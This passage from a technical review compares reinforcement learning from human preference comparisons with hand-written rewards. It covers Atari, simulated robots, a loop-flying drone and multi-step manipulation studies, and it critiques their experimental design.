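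- a sampling error proportional to √(L/N), because longer clips mean fewer comparisons
- an error of up to γᴸ⁻¹ν from misjudging what happens next

With γ = 0.99, a 20-step clip leaves 83% of the second error and a 50-step clip leaves 61%. Longer clips are therefore worth using only when there are enough of them to keep the sampling error low. In a test on the half-cheetah with clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps, the best length increased as the judge watched more steps.

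Assmus and colleagues' results support comparing clips instead of whole trajectories on long tasks. But the researchers didn't compare SP3O with an agent trained on the task's own reward, so the results don't show how much performance either approach loses compared with training on that reward.

### Choices that no single reward explains

All the methods so far assume that people's choices reflect a single numerical scale. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, drop this assumption. One of their examples is a person who judges a robot on position, speed and stability and prefers whichever behaviour is better on two of the three. Suppose three behaviours have these scores:

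| Behaviour | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose A beats B on position and speed, B beats C on position and stability, and C beats A on speed and stability. Someone who prefers whichever option wins on more features will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can match these preferences, which are called intransitive. Intransitive preferences can also arise when researchers pool answers from people who are each consistent. If three people each care about a different feature, a majority vote produces the same circle.

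Colaço Carr and colleagues' framework, the Markov decision contest, replaces the reward function with a preference margin, M, which compares two steps. A step is a situation and the action taken in it. M(x, y) is positive if step x is preferred to step y, and M(y, x) = −M(x, y). An ordinary reward is the special case M(x, y) = r(x) − r(y). A policy is optimal if no other policy beats it on average when someone compares random steps from the two. If behaviour A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, all by the same margin, the best policy spends a third of its time on each, because a policy that favoured A, for example, would lose to one that favoured C.

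In theory, giving up the single reward loses little. Under a standard assumption about the environment, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current situation, not on the history. As with an ordinary reward, a computer can find this policy exactly in time polynomial in the number of situations and actions.

For larger problems, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI), which repeats three operations:

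1. Run the current policy and score each step by its average margin over the policy's other steps.
2. For each action, add up the scores that follow it, as an ordinary algorithm would add up rewards.
3. Make actions with high totals more likely.

If preferences are intransitive, the policy could keep switching from A to C to B and back to A. The final policy therefore matches the average behaviour over all rounds. The upper bound on its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

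The researchers tested HPI and a variant, HPI-Clip, on 13 simulated robot tasks with a default horizon of 2,048 steps, although some episodes ended early. In 11 tasks, a program derived the margins from the task's own reward. The other two tasks had intransitive preferences. In one, which used a walking robot, height was preferred to speed, speed to stability, and stability to height. The researchers compared both methods with SPPO, which gives every step the average score of its whole trajectory. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method learned significantly faster or slower than SPPO, over ten runs per task.

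| Tasks | HPI faster | HPI slower | HPI-Clip faster | HPI-Clip slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 standard tasks | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 11 standard tasks, learned preferences | 8 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 intransitive tasks | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

For the second row, the program learned the preferences from 100,000 simulated comparisons per task. The researchers varied the number of steps SPPO averaged over to test whether averaging over the trajectory explained its slower learning. In most environments, performance fell as that number grew, which suggests that poor credit assignment was at least partly responsible.

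Colaço Carr and colleagues also trained PPO on the 11 standard tasks' own rewards, but reported the results as learning curves without a numerical comparison. HPI-Clip's update is the same as PPO's when the margins are differences in reward, so there is little reason to expect it to beat PPO on those tasks. No reward function could express the goal of the intransitive tasks, so PPO had no equivalent reward to train on.

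In the main tests, the program could compare any two single steps directly. People compare clips, so to use human answers, HPI would first need a model that splits each preference between clips into margins for single steps. Many splits would fit the same answer.

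## Results on games, simulated robots and a drone

The test of a learned reward is how well an agent trained on it performs. Christiano and colleagues ran this test on standard benchmark tasks, each with a hand-written reward that they call the true reward. They hid this reward, trained agents on people's comparisons of clips, and then used the hidden reward to score the agents. For comparison, they trained some agents directly on the true reward and others on answers from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

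### Eight simulated robots

The robot tasks ranged from keeping a pendulum upright to making a four-legged "ant" walk. People compared 700 pairs of clips for each task. With that many labels, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, although their training was less stable. People's answers ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, depending on the task.

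Preferences did better in two cases. Agents trained on 1,400 labels from the program did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. For the ant, people's answers worked significantly better than the same number of answers from the program. The instructions told people to prefer an upright robot first and use speed only as a tiebreaker. The true reward's own bonus for staying upright was less helpful. So the useful idea came from the researchers who wrote the instructions, and an engineer might have got a similar benefit by changing the bonus.

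Several details make small differences hard to interpret. Each result with human answers comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of five runs. Christiano and colleagues also changed the benchmark's rewards, for example by removing a penalty for large motor forces because people can't see these forces in a video. And if only the agents with learned rewards got the exploration bonus, the bonus could explain part of their slight advantage at 1,400 labels.

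These tasks have many steps, but most of them reward the robot for what it is doing at each moment, such as moving to the right. No robot had to finish one subtask before starting the next.

### Seven Atari games

The researchers collected 5,500 human comparisons for each Atari game. The contractors first played the game for five minutes. The researchers covered the on-screen score so that the reward model couldn't use it. The table compares agents trained on the program's labels with agents trained on the true reward.

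| Result with the program's labels | Games |
|---|---|
| Matched the true reward or came close | BeamRider, Pong |
| Came close eventually, but learned more slowly | Seaquest, Qbert |
| Improved substantially, but never matched it | Space Invaders, Breakout |
| Learned poorly, as did agents with the true reward | Enduro |

People's labels usually worked as well as the program's or slightly worse. Agents trained on 5,500 human labels often did about as well as agents trained on 3,300 of the program's. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of under two seconds are confusing in that game. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote in *Learning through human feedback* that the method "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. That seems harsh for Breakout, where agents trained on the program's labels scored 20, or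 50 with enough labels.

Enduro shows the clearest advantage for human labels and is the most relevant result for long tasks. The player drives a car and earns points by overtaking others. An untrained agent almost never overtakes anyone by chance, so neither the true reward nor the program's labels give it much to learn from. But people tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent they trained beat the one trained on the true reward.

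However, this win depends on the learning algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used A2C, and they note that their result was only comparable to what DQN, another standard algorithm, achieves with the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues later used DQN with a program's labels and no demonstrations, and scored about 1,600 in Enduro, where A2C had scored zero with a program's labels. An engineer whose A2C agent failed at Enduro could therefore have switched algorithms instead of asking people for thousands of answers.

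Ibarz and colleagues also compared learned and true rewards on nine games, using the same algorithm and human demonstrations for both. A program supplied the labels. The learned reward led to higher scores in Pong (19 against 11) and Private Eye (52,000 against 42,500) and lower scores in the other seven. Agents trained on the learned reward got 79% of the true-reward agents' score in Beamrider but only 4% in Seaquest.

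In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air, and the agents never learned to do so. Ibarz and colleagues had replaced the end of a game with a small penalty, and an agent could earn back more than the penalty by staying underwater and shooting. The comparisons also didn't show that bringing divers to the surface was worth far more than shooting enemies, because a choice between rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as a choice between 10 and 100. A hand-written reward specifies such differences directly. It also scores every step, whereas the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

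### Why people's answers can speed up learning

Christiano and colleagues attribute the cases where learned rewards did better than hand-written ones to reward shaping, which means rewarding progress toward a goal. Overtaking a car in Enduro takes a long series of steering decisions, and the agent gets the true reward only at the end. When people prefer clips in which the agent gets closer to the next car, it can learn from that progress much earlier. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) suggests that people sometimes shape the reward better than the person who wrote the original.

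*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why this could happen. If people judge clips by regret, but the program is designed as though they add up the reward in each clip, then the "reward" it learns is actually how much worse each action is than the best one available.

For the earlier robot that loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal, a step towards the goal has a regret of 0 and a step away has a regret of 2. The program learns the negatives of these regrets, 0 and −2, as rewards.

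| Move | Reward the person has in mind | Reward the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −1 | 0 |
| Away from the goal | −1 | −2 |

The robot can tell these moves apart after one step with the learned reward, but with the person's own reward it must first reach the goal and work backwards. Knox and colleagues show that the learned reward is the one an engineer would get from potential-based shaping with the best possible potential. An engineer would have to solve the task before writing this reward, but people can supply it just by recognising good decisions.

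In 100 small simulated worlds, Q-learning learned faster from a reward learned from preferences than from the true reward. But the preferences came from a program that gave 100,000 error-free answers, far more than anyone collects from people. Errors in the estimated reward can give a loop of actions a positive total reward, and the agent may then repeat the loop forever instead of finishing the task.

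This explanation doesn't account for the learned reward's slight advantage on the simulated robots with 1,400 labels, because the program that supplied those labels did add up the reward in each clip. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model gave positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. This is plausible because training raises the predicted reward of every step in a preferred clip.

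People can shape a reward badly too. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning did better than the program only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive.

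In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) compared rewards learned from people's judgements with dense rewards designed by experts. They used ratings from 50 people who each watched agents learn three visual games, for 5 minutes in one game and 10 in each of the others. Because people's standards drifted as the agents improved, the program compared only moments within the same five seconds. It then combined the 50 people's reward models by a vote. In the more complex games, agents trained on the combined reward beat agents trained on the experts' rewards.

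However, that takes more than eight hours of human time for each of the ten-minute games. The agents also received the game's own sparse reward while people were rating them, so the result is better evidence for adding people's judgements to a written reward than for replacing it.

### Backflips and who taught them

Contractors who were unfamiliar with the tasks labelled six of the eight robot tasks. Because of time constraints, one of the researchers labelled the other two, a reaching arm and the running "half-cheetah".

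The researchers also did the labelling for all the new behaviours, which had no benchmark reward. They used 900 answers to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, 800 to teach the half-cheetah to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach the car in Enduro to stay level with other cars. Each robot behaviour took less than an hour of labelling. Leike and colleagues mention the backflip as an example of what a non-expert's feedback can teach, but the people who gave the feedback had designed the learning method.

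OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand. Their code rewards backward rotation and increases this reward if the robot is high up, works its joints or slides backwards. The robot learned to backflip, but the researchers found the result "a lot less elegant" than the backflip trained on preferences. The code has no term for landing upright, which the robot trained on preferences learned to do.

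This is a rare direct comparison of engineering time with labelling time, and labelling took less than half as long. But it covers only one behaviour, and the judges had produced both results themselves and knew which was which.

### A drone that flies loops

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, trained a drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Their hand-written reward has three terms:

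reward = 0.5 × speed around the circle − 3 × distance from the circle's plane − penalties for jerky commands

The speed term stops growing above a maximum. The penalties have small weights, 0.008 for commands that rotate the drone and 0.0001 for thrust.

Their method, REC, trains five reward models and uses the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. At each step, it calculates the mean and standard deviation of the five predictions. Adding up the means gives a clip's expected total, μ. Adding up the squared standard deviations and taking the square root gives the uncertainty of that total, σ. In place of the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

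P(A) = N((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. For the earlier pair of clips with totals of 3.0 and 2.0, the Bradley–Terry model gave clip A a 73% chance of being preferred. REC gives it 92% if each total has an uncertainty of 0.5, but only 64% if each has an uncertainty of 2. The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent. The true uncertainty is larger if a model that overrates one moment of a loop also overrates the next, which seems likely.

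REC also gives the agent a random bonus for reaching situations where the reward models disagree. Before each round of retraining, REC resets the reward model that did worst on the newest answers.

A program used the hand-written reward to supply 1,000 labels. The table shows the highest score each method reached during training, measured by the same reward, over three runs.

| Training method | Average score | Standard deviation |
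|---|---|---|
| Written reward | 432.4 | 190.8 |
| REC | 382.4 | 80.8 |
| Standard method for learning from preferences | 238.9 | 157.5 |

REC reached 88.4% of the written reward's score, and the standard method reached 55.2%. But the scores varied very widely, because many agents never got beyond an initial half-flip. By a rough calculation, REC's lead over the standard method is only 1.4 times its standard error, and REC's deficit against the written reward is less than half its standard error. Three runs are too few to establish either difference.

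The tests of REC's separate parts are just as noisy. The new formula raised the standard method's score to 281.0, adding the random bonus lowered it to 153.9, and adding the resets raised it to 382.4. Merk and colleagues credit the formula and the bonus with the largest gains. That fits the results on their second task, a simulated walking robot, but not those on the drone.

One person then compared 1,064 pairs of clips from simulated flights, gave valid answers for 1,000 and couldn't choose between the clips in the other 64. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The resulting policy flew loops on a real 220-gram drone without further training, as did the policies from the other three methods. Merk and colleagues also used human preferences to teach the drone a vertical figure of eight, for which they had no written reward.

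### When the designer disagrees with the reward

Merk and colleagues checked how often the written reward would have given the same answer as the person.

| | Person chose clip 1 | Person chose clip 2 | Person declared a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward favoured clip 1 | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Reward favoured clip 2 | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Excluding the 76 ties, the person and the written reward agreed on 323 + 238 = 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The written reward's Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is therefore (561 − 363)/924 = 0.21, far below the value of 1 that indicates perfect agreement.

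The person who gave these answers had also designed the reward, so the disagreement can't come from misunderstanding the task. The disagreement suggests the reward misses much of what its designer wanted to see. According to Merk and colleagues, people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and look, and such judgments are hard to write as a score for each step. But the result provides no direct evidence about non-experts, who might agree with the reward more or less often.

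Some of the disagreement may have other causes. The program chose at least a third of the later pairs because its reward models made conflicting predictions about them, and such pairs are often hard to judge. A person watching a video also can't see energy use or exact rotation rates, and their answer can depend on the camera angle. Merk and colleagues don't report showing the same pair twice, so it's unclear how often the person would have contradicted their own answer.

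Even so, 39.3% is a high rate of disagreement. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten people who use reinforcement learning in their daily work compared pairs of clips, and their answers contradicted the true reward 12.8% of the time. Ibarz and colleagues observed error rates of 5% to 10% on Atari. Moving to the right and hitting the ball are much easier to specify than a good-looking loop.

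### The problem with scoring by the written reward

REC's 88.4% comes from an experiment that used the hand-written reward both to answer the preference questions and to score the agents. The learned reward was an approximate copy of the written one, made from 1,000 answers, and contained no extra information about what a good loop looks like. In such a test, a learned reward can beat the original only by being easier to learn from. The score can't show whether the learned reward better captures what people want.

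An agent that learns from human answers but is still scored with the written reward loses points wherever people's preferences differ from that reward. The Enduro car trained to stay level with traffic does what its trainers asked but would get a very low game score. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most volunteers preferred the lower-scoring clip in some comparisons, even though the interface displayed the scores. Merk and colleagues didn't report a written-reward score for the policy trained on human answers, but it would have meant little because the person giving the answers often disagreed with the reward.

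Researchers use synthetic labels because testing many methods with real people is slow, as *B-Pref* explains. The main experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) still used only synthetic labels. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveyed published work on learning from preferences, excluding language models and pure theory, and several of the studies it lists had ten or fewer participants. According to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), researchers had tested fewer than half of the methods proposed between 2012 and 2024 on anyone but themselves.

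A benchmark can also make a learned reward look better than it is. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) point out that agents driven only by curiosity get high scores in many Atari games, because a player who does badly gets stuck or dies and sees nothing new. They also cite an agent that was trained with a constant reward to control a one-legged robot and reached about a third of an expert's score. Because the episode ends when the robot falls, a constant reward in effect rewards staying upright. Christiano and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by hiding the ends of episodes.

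### What a fairer test would measure

Shah and colleagues designed a competition without any written reward. Its four tasks take place in the video game Minecraft and are defined only by descriptions in English. In one, the agent must build a house in the style of a village without damaging the village. People who have read a task's description watch videos of two agents and decide which did the task better. A rating system like those used for chess players turns these decisions into scores. The scores will vary somewhat with the judges, who may put too much weight on something unimportant.

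The same approach could compare a written reward with a learned one. One agent would train on the best reward an engineer could write in a fixed number of hours, and another on comparisons that non-experts made in the same number of hours. Each would get the same amount of practice and an algorithm suited to its reward. Judges who had neither written the reward nor labelled clips would then watch both agents without knowing which was which. Where a task has a clear result, such as the number of complete loops or items in place, the researchers would also count that, since judges can miss things in a video.

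Merk and colleagues have already flown loops with the drone, using policies trained on each kind of reward, so they would only need to film the flights and find people to watch them.

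## Results on multi-step manipulation

A drone flying loops repeats one manoeuvre, but a robot that has to open a cabinet and then a microwave can't practise the second subtask properly until it can do the first. Besides changing the reward, most researchers who have used human judgements on tasks like this also shortened the task, changed how the robot explores, or asked people several questions about each pair of attempts.

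### Choosing skills instead of motor commands

If the table-setting robot chose among skills that each last ten motor commands, it would make 100 decisions per attempt instead of 1,000. With skills of about 100 commands, such as picking up an object, it would make about ten. Fewer decisions simplify credit assignment and make an accidental success more likely.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Skill Preferences*, learned ten-command skills for a simulated robot arm in a kitchen. They started with 1,202 recordings, half from experts and half of random movement. A program labelled 120 of them as purposeful or random, and the researchers used these labels to train a classifier to recognise purposeful movement. They then trained a neural network to compress ten commands into a short code, which represents a skill, and to turn the code back into commands. Recordings that the classifier rated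 as purposeful counted for more in this training.

The agent then learned which skill to use in each situation, using PEBBLE's method for learning a reward from comparisons. The reward model scored skills instead of single commands, so a clip of five skills covered 50 commands. Most tasks needed between 300 and 1,000 comparisons, and tripling the number made little difference. A program made every comparison, preferring the clip in which the agent made more progress towards the finished state of the kitchen.

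The six tasks had one, two or three subtasks, such as opening the microwave and moving the kettle. On five of them, the agent eventually matched SPiRL, an earlier skill-learning method that used only expert recordings and the true reward. Wang and colleagues report success rates only as learning curves. They describe SPiRL as a method for sparse rewards, so it probably didn't have a carefully tuned dense reward here.

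The skills seem to have mattered at least as much as the preferences. An agent that had the true reward and expert recordings, but chose single commands, did worse than the agent with skills and a learned reward. So did a version of PEBBLE that first imitated the expert recordings. Without the 120 labels, random movements counted as much as expert ones, and the agent couldn't solve any of the tasks.

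Wang and colleagues also replaced the comparisons with the same number of yes-or-no answers about whether a subtask was complete. Comparisons worked better on five of the six tasks. They rewarded the agent for partial progress, while the yes-or-no answers produced another sparse reward.

### Rating a skill before the robot uses it

Hiranaka, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Primitive Skill-based Robot Learning from Human Evaluative Feedback*, gave their robot five ready-made skills: reach, pick, place, push and release. In their system, SEED, the robot proposes a skill and its coordinates, and a screen marks the spot on a camera image. A person rates the proposal as good or bad, and the robot carries it out only if the rating is good. For example, the person can reject a proposal to pick up a broom if the marked spot is too far from the handle.

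One part of the network learns to predict these ratings, and the rest learns to propose actions with high predicted ratings. The method doesn't add up later ratings, so it doesn't need to assign credit across steps. The person has to judge whether each action is a good decision for the whole task, much as in the regret model. This is manageable because each proposal is a recognisable action, unlike a tiny movement of one joint.

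In simulation, SEED learned to stack two blocks in about 800,000 motor commands. Hiranaka and colleagues compared it with MAPLE, which uses similar skills but learns from a sparse reward, and with a version of MAPLE that adds a hand-written "affordance" score. This score rewards the robot for using skills in sensible places, such as pushing only near objects it can push. In earlier research, the version with this score needed about four million commands to learn stacking.

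In simulation, a program supplied SEED's ratings using the same kind of affordance scores, so the comparison is less favourable to human ratings than it looks. The result shows instead that affordance knowledge is more useful as a rating of each action than as a small bonus. SEED also needed many ratings, roughly 8,000 for 800,000 commands at about 100 commands per skill.

One trainer per task rated a real robot's behavior. The tasks were sweeping a toy into a dustpan (two skills), putting a toy in a drawer and closing it (three), and cooking a hot dog (six). SEED learned all three tasks, while TAMER, an older method in which the trainer rates every small movement, never completed any of them with the same number of ratings. Each trainer trained the robot twice, and the second attempt went much better, apparently because the trainers had learned to give better ratings.

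The real-robot comparison with a hand-written reward covered only the first step of the hot dog task, picking up a skillet. Within 250 skill choices, SEED succeeded nine times on average and MAPLE with the affordance score succeeded once. Hiranaka and colleagues didn't run MAPLE on the full task because of its low success rate and the risk of damage. Across the three tasks, MAPLE caused safety violations about three to eight times as often per decision as SEED. SEED's reward combined human feedback with a hand-written penalty of 0.1 for aiming a skill away from any relevant object.

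### Preferences as a guide to exploration

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, use preferences to help an agent find a sparse reward. Their method, LOPE, has no reward model. It keeps the eight best attempts so far, according to whoever judges them, and updates the policy in two steps. The first moves the policy towards more of the task's own reward. The second moves it towards the situations that appear in the eight attempts, by reducing this distance:

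distance = (similarity within the agent's attempt) − 2 × (similarity between the two attempts) + (similarity within the preferred attempt)

Each similarity is an average over pairs of situations. If the similarity is 0.6 within each attempt and 0.1 between attempts, the distance is 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.6 = 1. The distance falls to 0 when the similarity between attempts is also 0.6.

The main test of LOPE on ordered subtasks is a 26 × 36 grid in which the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a treasure. Only reaching the treasure earns a reward. LOPE learned faster than the methods it was compared with, which included PPO and several methods that add exploration or imitate the agent's own past successes. The agent never found the treasure without the preference step. It still found the treasure when the reward step was removed, but learned slowly.

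The preferences followed a fixed rule, which favoured attempts that got past the key, the door and the entrance to the treasure room, and then those with fewer steps. An engineer who knows this order could turn it into potential-based bonuses, as in Klassen's four-flag grid, but the researchers didn't test that. The judging is also laborious because each new attempt has to be compared with all eight stored ones. This takes 64 comparisons per round on the grid and 240 in a maze for a four-legged robot, although the number falls later in training.

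The only comparison with a dense hand-written reward used simulated running and hopping tasks, where LOPE's score gradually approached that of PPO trained on the benchmark's own reward. None of LOPE's tasks involves handling objects.

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, applied a related idea to manipulation and used real non-experts. Their method, HuGE, shows people two situations and asks which is closer to the goal. A network learns from these answers to estimate how close a situation is to the goal. The robot usually returns to a situation it has already reached that seems close to the goal, then tries random actions from there. When setting a table, it might return to the point where the plate and fork are in place and then experiment with the knife.

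The policy learns separately from people's answers, by treating whatever the robot reached as if that had been its goal. If an attempt ends with the fork on the floor, the policy uses it as an example of how to put a fork there. Wrong answers therefore make the robot explore unhelpful places, but they don't teach it that those places are good. In simulation, adding errors to the answers slowed learning but didn't lower the final success rate.

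In the test with non-experts, 109 volunteers in 13 countries gave 2,678 answers comparing pictures of a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet. The volunteers were acquaintances of the research team, and most spent about two minutes on the task. The robot did better with their answers than with answers from a program. It also did better than with 1,670 answers from four people, but that comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from having more people or more answers.

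### A learned reward against a staged written reward

Torne and colleagues also trained PPO on a dense written reward for each task. For the kitchen, it was

reward = −(distance from the arm to the current door) − (how far that door still has to move) − bonus × (number of doors after this one)

The third term adds a bonus for each finished subtask. Opening a door also switches the arm's target to a door further away, so the reward falls if the bonus is too small. Torne and colleagues say they did no reward engineering, and they used the same formula to generate the program's answers.

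They also trained PPO on a reward model learned from the program's answers, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows how far the robot was from the goal at the end of training, averaged over four runs. Lower is better, and the units differ between tasks.

| Task | Subtasks | Written dense reward | Reward learned from comparisons | HuGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a puck past walls | 1 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
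| Kitchen | 3 | 2.84 | 3.43 | 0.67 |
| Stacking blocks | 3 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Building a small castle | 4 | 12.75 | 12.54 | 0.36 |

The learned reward performed about as well as the hand-written one on manipulation, but mostly because both failed. In the kitchen task, results varied too much between runs for the difference between the two rewards to be meaningful. On the two building tasks, neither reward brought the robot close to the goal. In a large maze, by contrast, PPO reached the goal with the hand-written reward but ended 18.5 units away with the learned one.

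HuGE's success on the same tasks shows that comparisons can be more useful for deciding where to explore than as a reward to maximise. It doesn't show that comparisons beat a good written reward, because an engineer who saw the robot fail at stacking would normally change the bonus and try again.

*Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (Balsells, Torne et al., 2023), a follow-up project, used crowdsourced comparisons to train physical robots. The robots practised returning to the start as well as reaching the goal, so nobody had to reset the scene after every attempt. Forty online workers gave 453 answers over eight hours while a wheeled robot learned to cross a living room, and 22 workers gave 200 answers in an hour while an arm learned to push a bowl. Both robots started from about ten demonstrations and improved. Each task had a single goal, and the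 real-robot tests included no comparison with a hand-written reward.

### One comparison for each quality

In all these studies, a person gives a single judgment on each action, situation or attempt. Of two attempts at a long task, one may be faster and the other more careful, so a single judgment doesn't show why the person preferred one. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead have people compare two complete attempts on several named qualities, such as speed, cleanliness or the placement of a cup. People can also rate the attempts equal on a quality, but the program discards those answers.

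A single vision-language model serves as the reward model for all the qualities. It takes the name of a quality and camera images from the attempt. At each point in the attempt, it produces a score based on all the images so far, and the sum of these scores is the attempt's score for that quality. Training applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each quality separately. Because the name is ordinary text, the model can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same quality.

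The policy, a pretrained robot model, then learns by imitation from both good and bad attempts. Its instructions include the attempt's score on each quality:

score in the instructions = (attempt's score − average score) / standard deviation

If speed scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, an attempt that scores 7 comes with the instruction "speed: 1.5". The policy learns from these instructions what fast and slow attempts look like. When using the robot, the operator asks for high scores. The researchers can then collect new attempts, have people compare them, and train the policy again.

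Torne and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a real robot arm: setting a table with two plates, a cup and cutlery; moving toast to a plate, preferably with a spatula; folding shorts three times; and putting a cube into whichever of three bowls the operator named. The table shows success rates from about 20 attempts per task.

| Training method | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
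|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Imitating demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| One overall preference, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| One overall preference, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Separate qualities | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

The reported gain of 38 percentage points is the difference between 75% and 37%, the average for imitation with successful attempts added. The cube task inflates this gain slightly, because most of the other methods could not be told which bowl to use and scored close to the one in three expected by chance. Without that task, the gain is 33 points.

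In table setting, the task with the most objects, the lead over the best alternative was only 17 points. These figures presumably include partial credit, since a plain success rate over 20 attempts would be a multiple of 5%. The robot may have set the table perfectly in fewer than 94% of attempts. Robots trained on success alone put the items in the right places but often dropped the plates, because a dropped plate still counts as a success if it lands where it should.

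### Skill rewards in simulation

The simulated tests help separate the effects of naming qualities and of the training method. In the first task, the robot had to put bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. People or programs can judge these attempts on five aspects, and the researchers used 70 pairs with five judgements each. In the second task, the robot had to quickly put a nut on the right-hand peg. The researchers then tested the same policy with the left-hand peg as the target.

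| Training method | Bread and can | Nut on right peg | Nut on left peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4% | 73%, 348 steps | 27%, 330 steps |
| Imitation with successful attempts | 9% | 92%, 406 steps | 0% |
| Success-based advantage | 17% | 89%, 356 steps | 9%, 318 steps |
| Separate qualities, averaged | 18% | 90%, 334 steps | 9%, 292 steps |
| One overall preference, same pairs | 73% | 89%, 396 steps | 97%, 377 steps |
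| One overall preference, more pairs | 79% | 95%, 392 steps | 96%, 391 steps |
| Separate qualities | 84% | 100%, 253 steps | 100%, 242 steps |

The success-based method assigns −1 per step and −100 for a failed attempt, which is the closest thing to a hand-written reward in the study. It uses this reward to estimate how much each step improves the robot's prospects, and the policy receives that estimate as an instruction. The method scored 17% on the bread and can because the recordings contained few complete successes.

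Naming separate qualities added little on this task. The difference between 84% and 79% is about half its standard error, with three training runs per method. How the policy used the scores mattered far more. "Separate qualities, averaged" has the same kind of reward model as the full method but reached only 18%. It combines the scores into one number and imitates high-scoring attempts more strongly. Whether a learned reward outperforms a written one could therefore depend on how the policy learns from each.

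### Recombining and steering behaviour

The nut task tests whether a policy can combine qualities that never occurred together in the recordings, which showed fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. When Torne and colleagues asked for the right peg and high speed, the robot took 253 steps on average, faster than any right-peg placement in the recordings. Policies trained on one overall preference, which can't specify peg and speed separately, took more than 390 steps.

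Asking for the left peg tests whether an operator can change the behaviour without retraining. If speed counts, Torne and colleagues are right that only their method does well on both pegs, but policies with one overall preference also put the nut on the left peg at least 96% of the time. Perhaps asking for a low overall score was enough, since the left peg is the only alternative to the right one. The cube task is a stricter test because it has three bowls. In that task, the separate scores led to the correct bowl 81% of the time.

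Both tests recombine or reverse qualities that people had already judged. The policy works with a fixed list of qualities, and the operator has to choose scores that the recordings cover. If the operator asks for far more speed than any recorded attempt showed, the policy could behave unpredictably.

### What the labels cost, and who gave them

For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs of attempts and made 1,477 judgements. They used 41 labels, which the researchers grouped into six topics, including speed, hygiene and plating quality. Each judgement took a little over half as long as an overall preference, because annotators watched each pair of videos once and answered several questions about it. Judging a pair on five qualities therefore took about 2.7 times as long as giving one overall preference.

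The extra time spent judging separate qualities did more than produce extra answers. For the table task, Torne and colleagues collected 1,625 overall preferences to match the number of answers from 325 pairs judged on five qualities, and the robot trained on overall preferences still did worse. They also plotted both learned rewards over one attempt. The scores for separate qualities changed when the robot placed the corresponding item, while the overall reward jumped near the end, when nothing important had happened. That jump is what poor credit assignment would look like, though the plot covers only one attempt.

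Annotators chose the qualities freely in only part of the study. The researchers fixed the list in advance for the table, the shorts and the cube. But they also describe annotators writing their own labels for the shorts, first about whether each fold happened and later, as the robot improved, about wrinkles and alignment, so the procedure for the shorts is unclear.

There is also no sign that the annotators were non-experts. The paper never describes them that way, and it credits three of the researchers with work on collecting preferences. Someone who knows how the reward model works may choose qualities that it can learn easily. A head waiter might name better qualities, or might say "it looks wrong", which gives the model much less information.

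### The missing comparison

None of these studies combines non-experts, a long task and a strong written reward.

| Method | Longest manipulation task | Source of the judgements | Strongest written reward tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill Preferences | 3 kitchen subtasks | Program | The benchmark's own, probably sparse |
| SEED | 6 skills, real robot | One trainer per task | Sparse reward plus affordance score, on one subtask |
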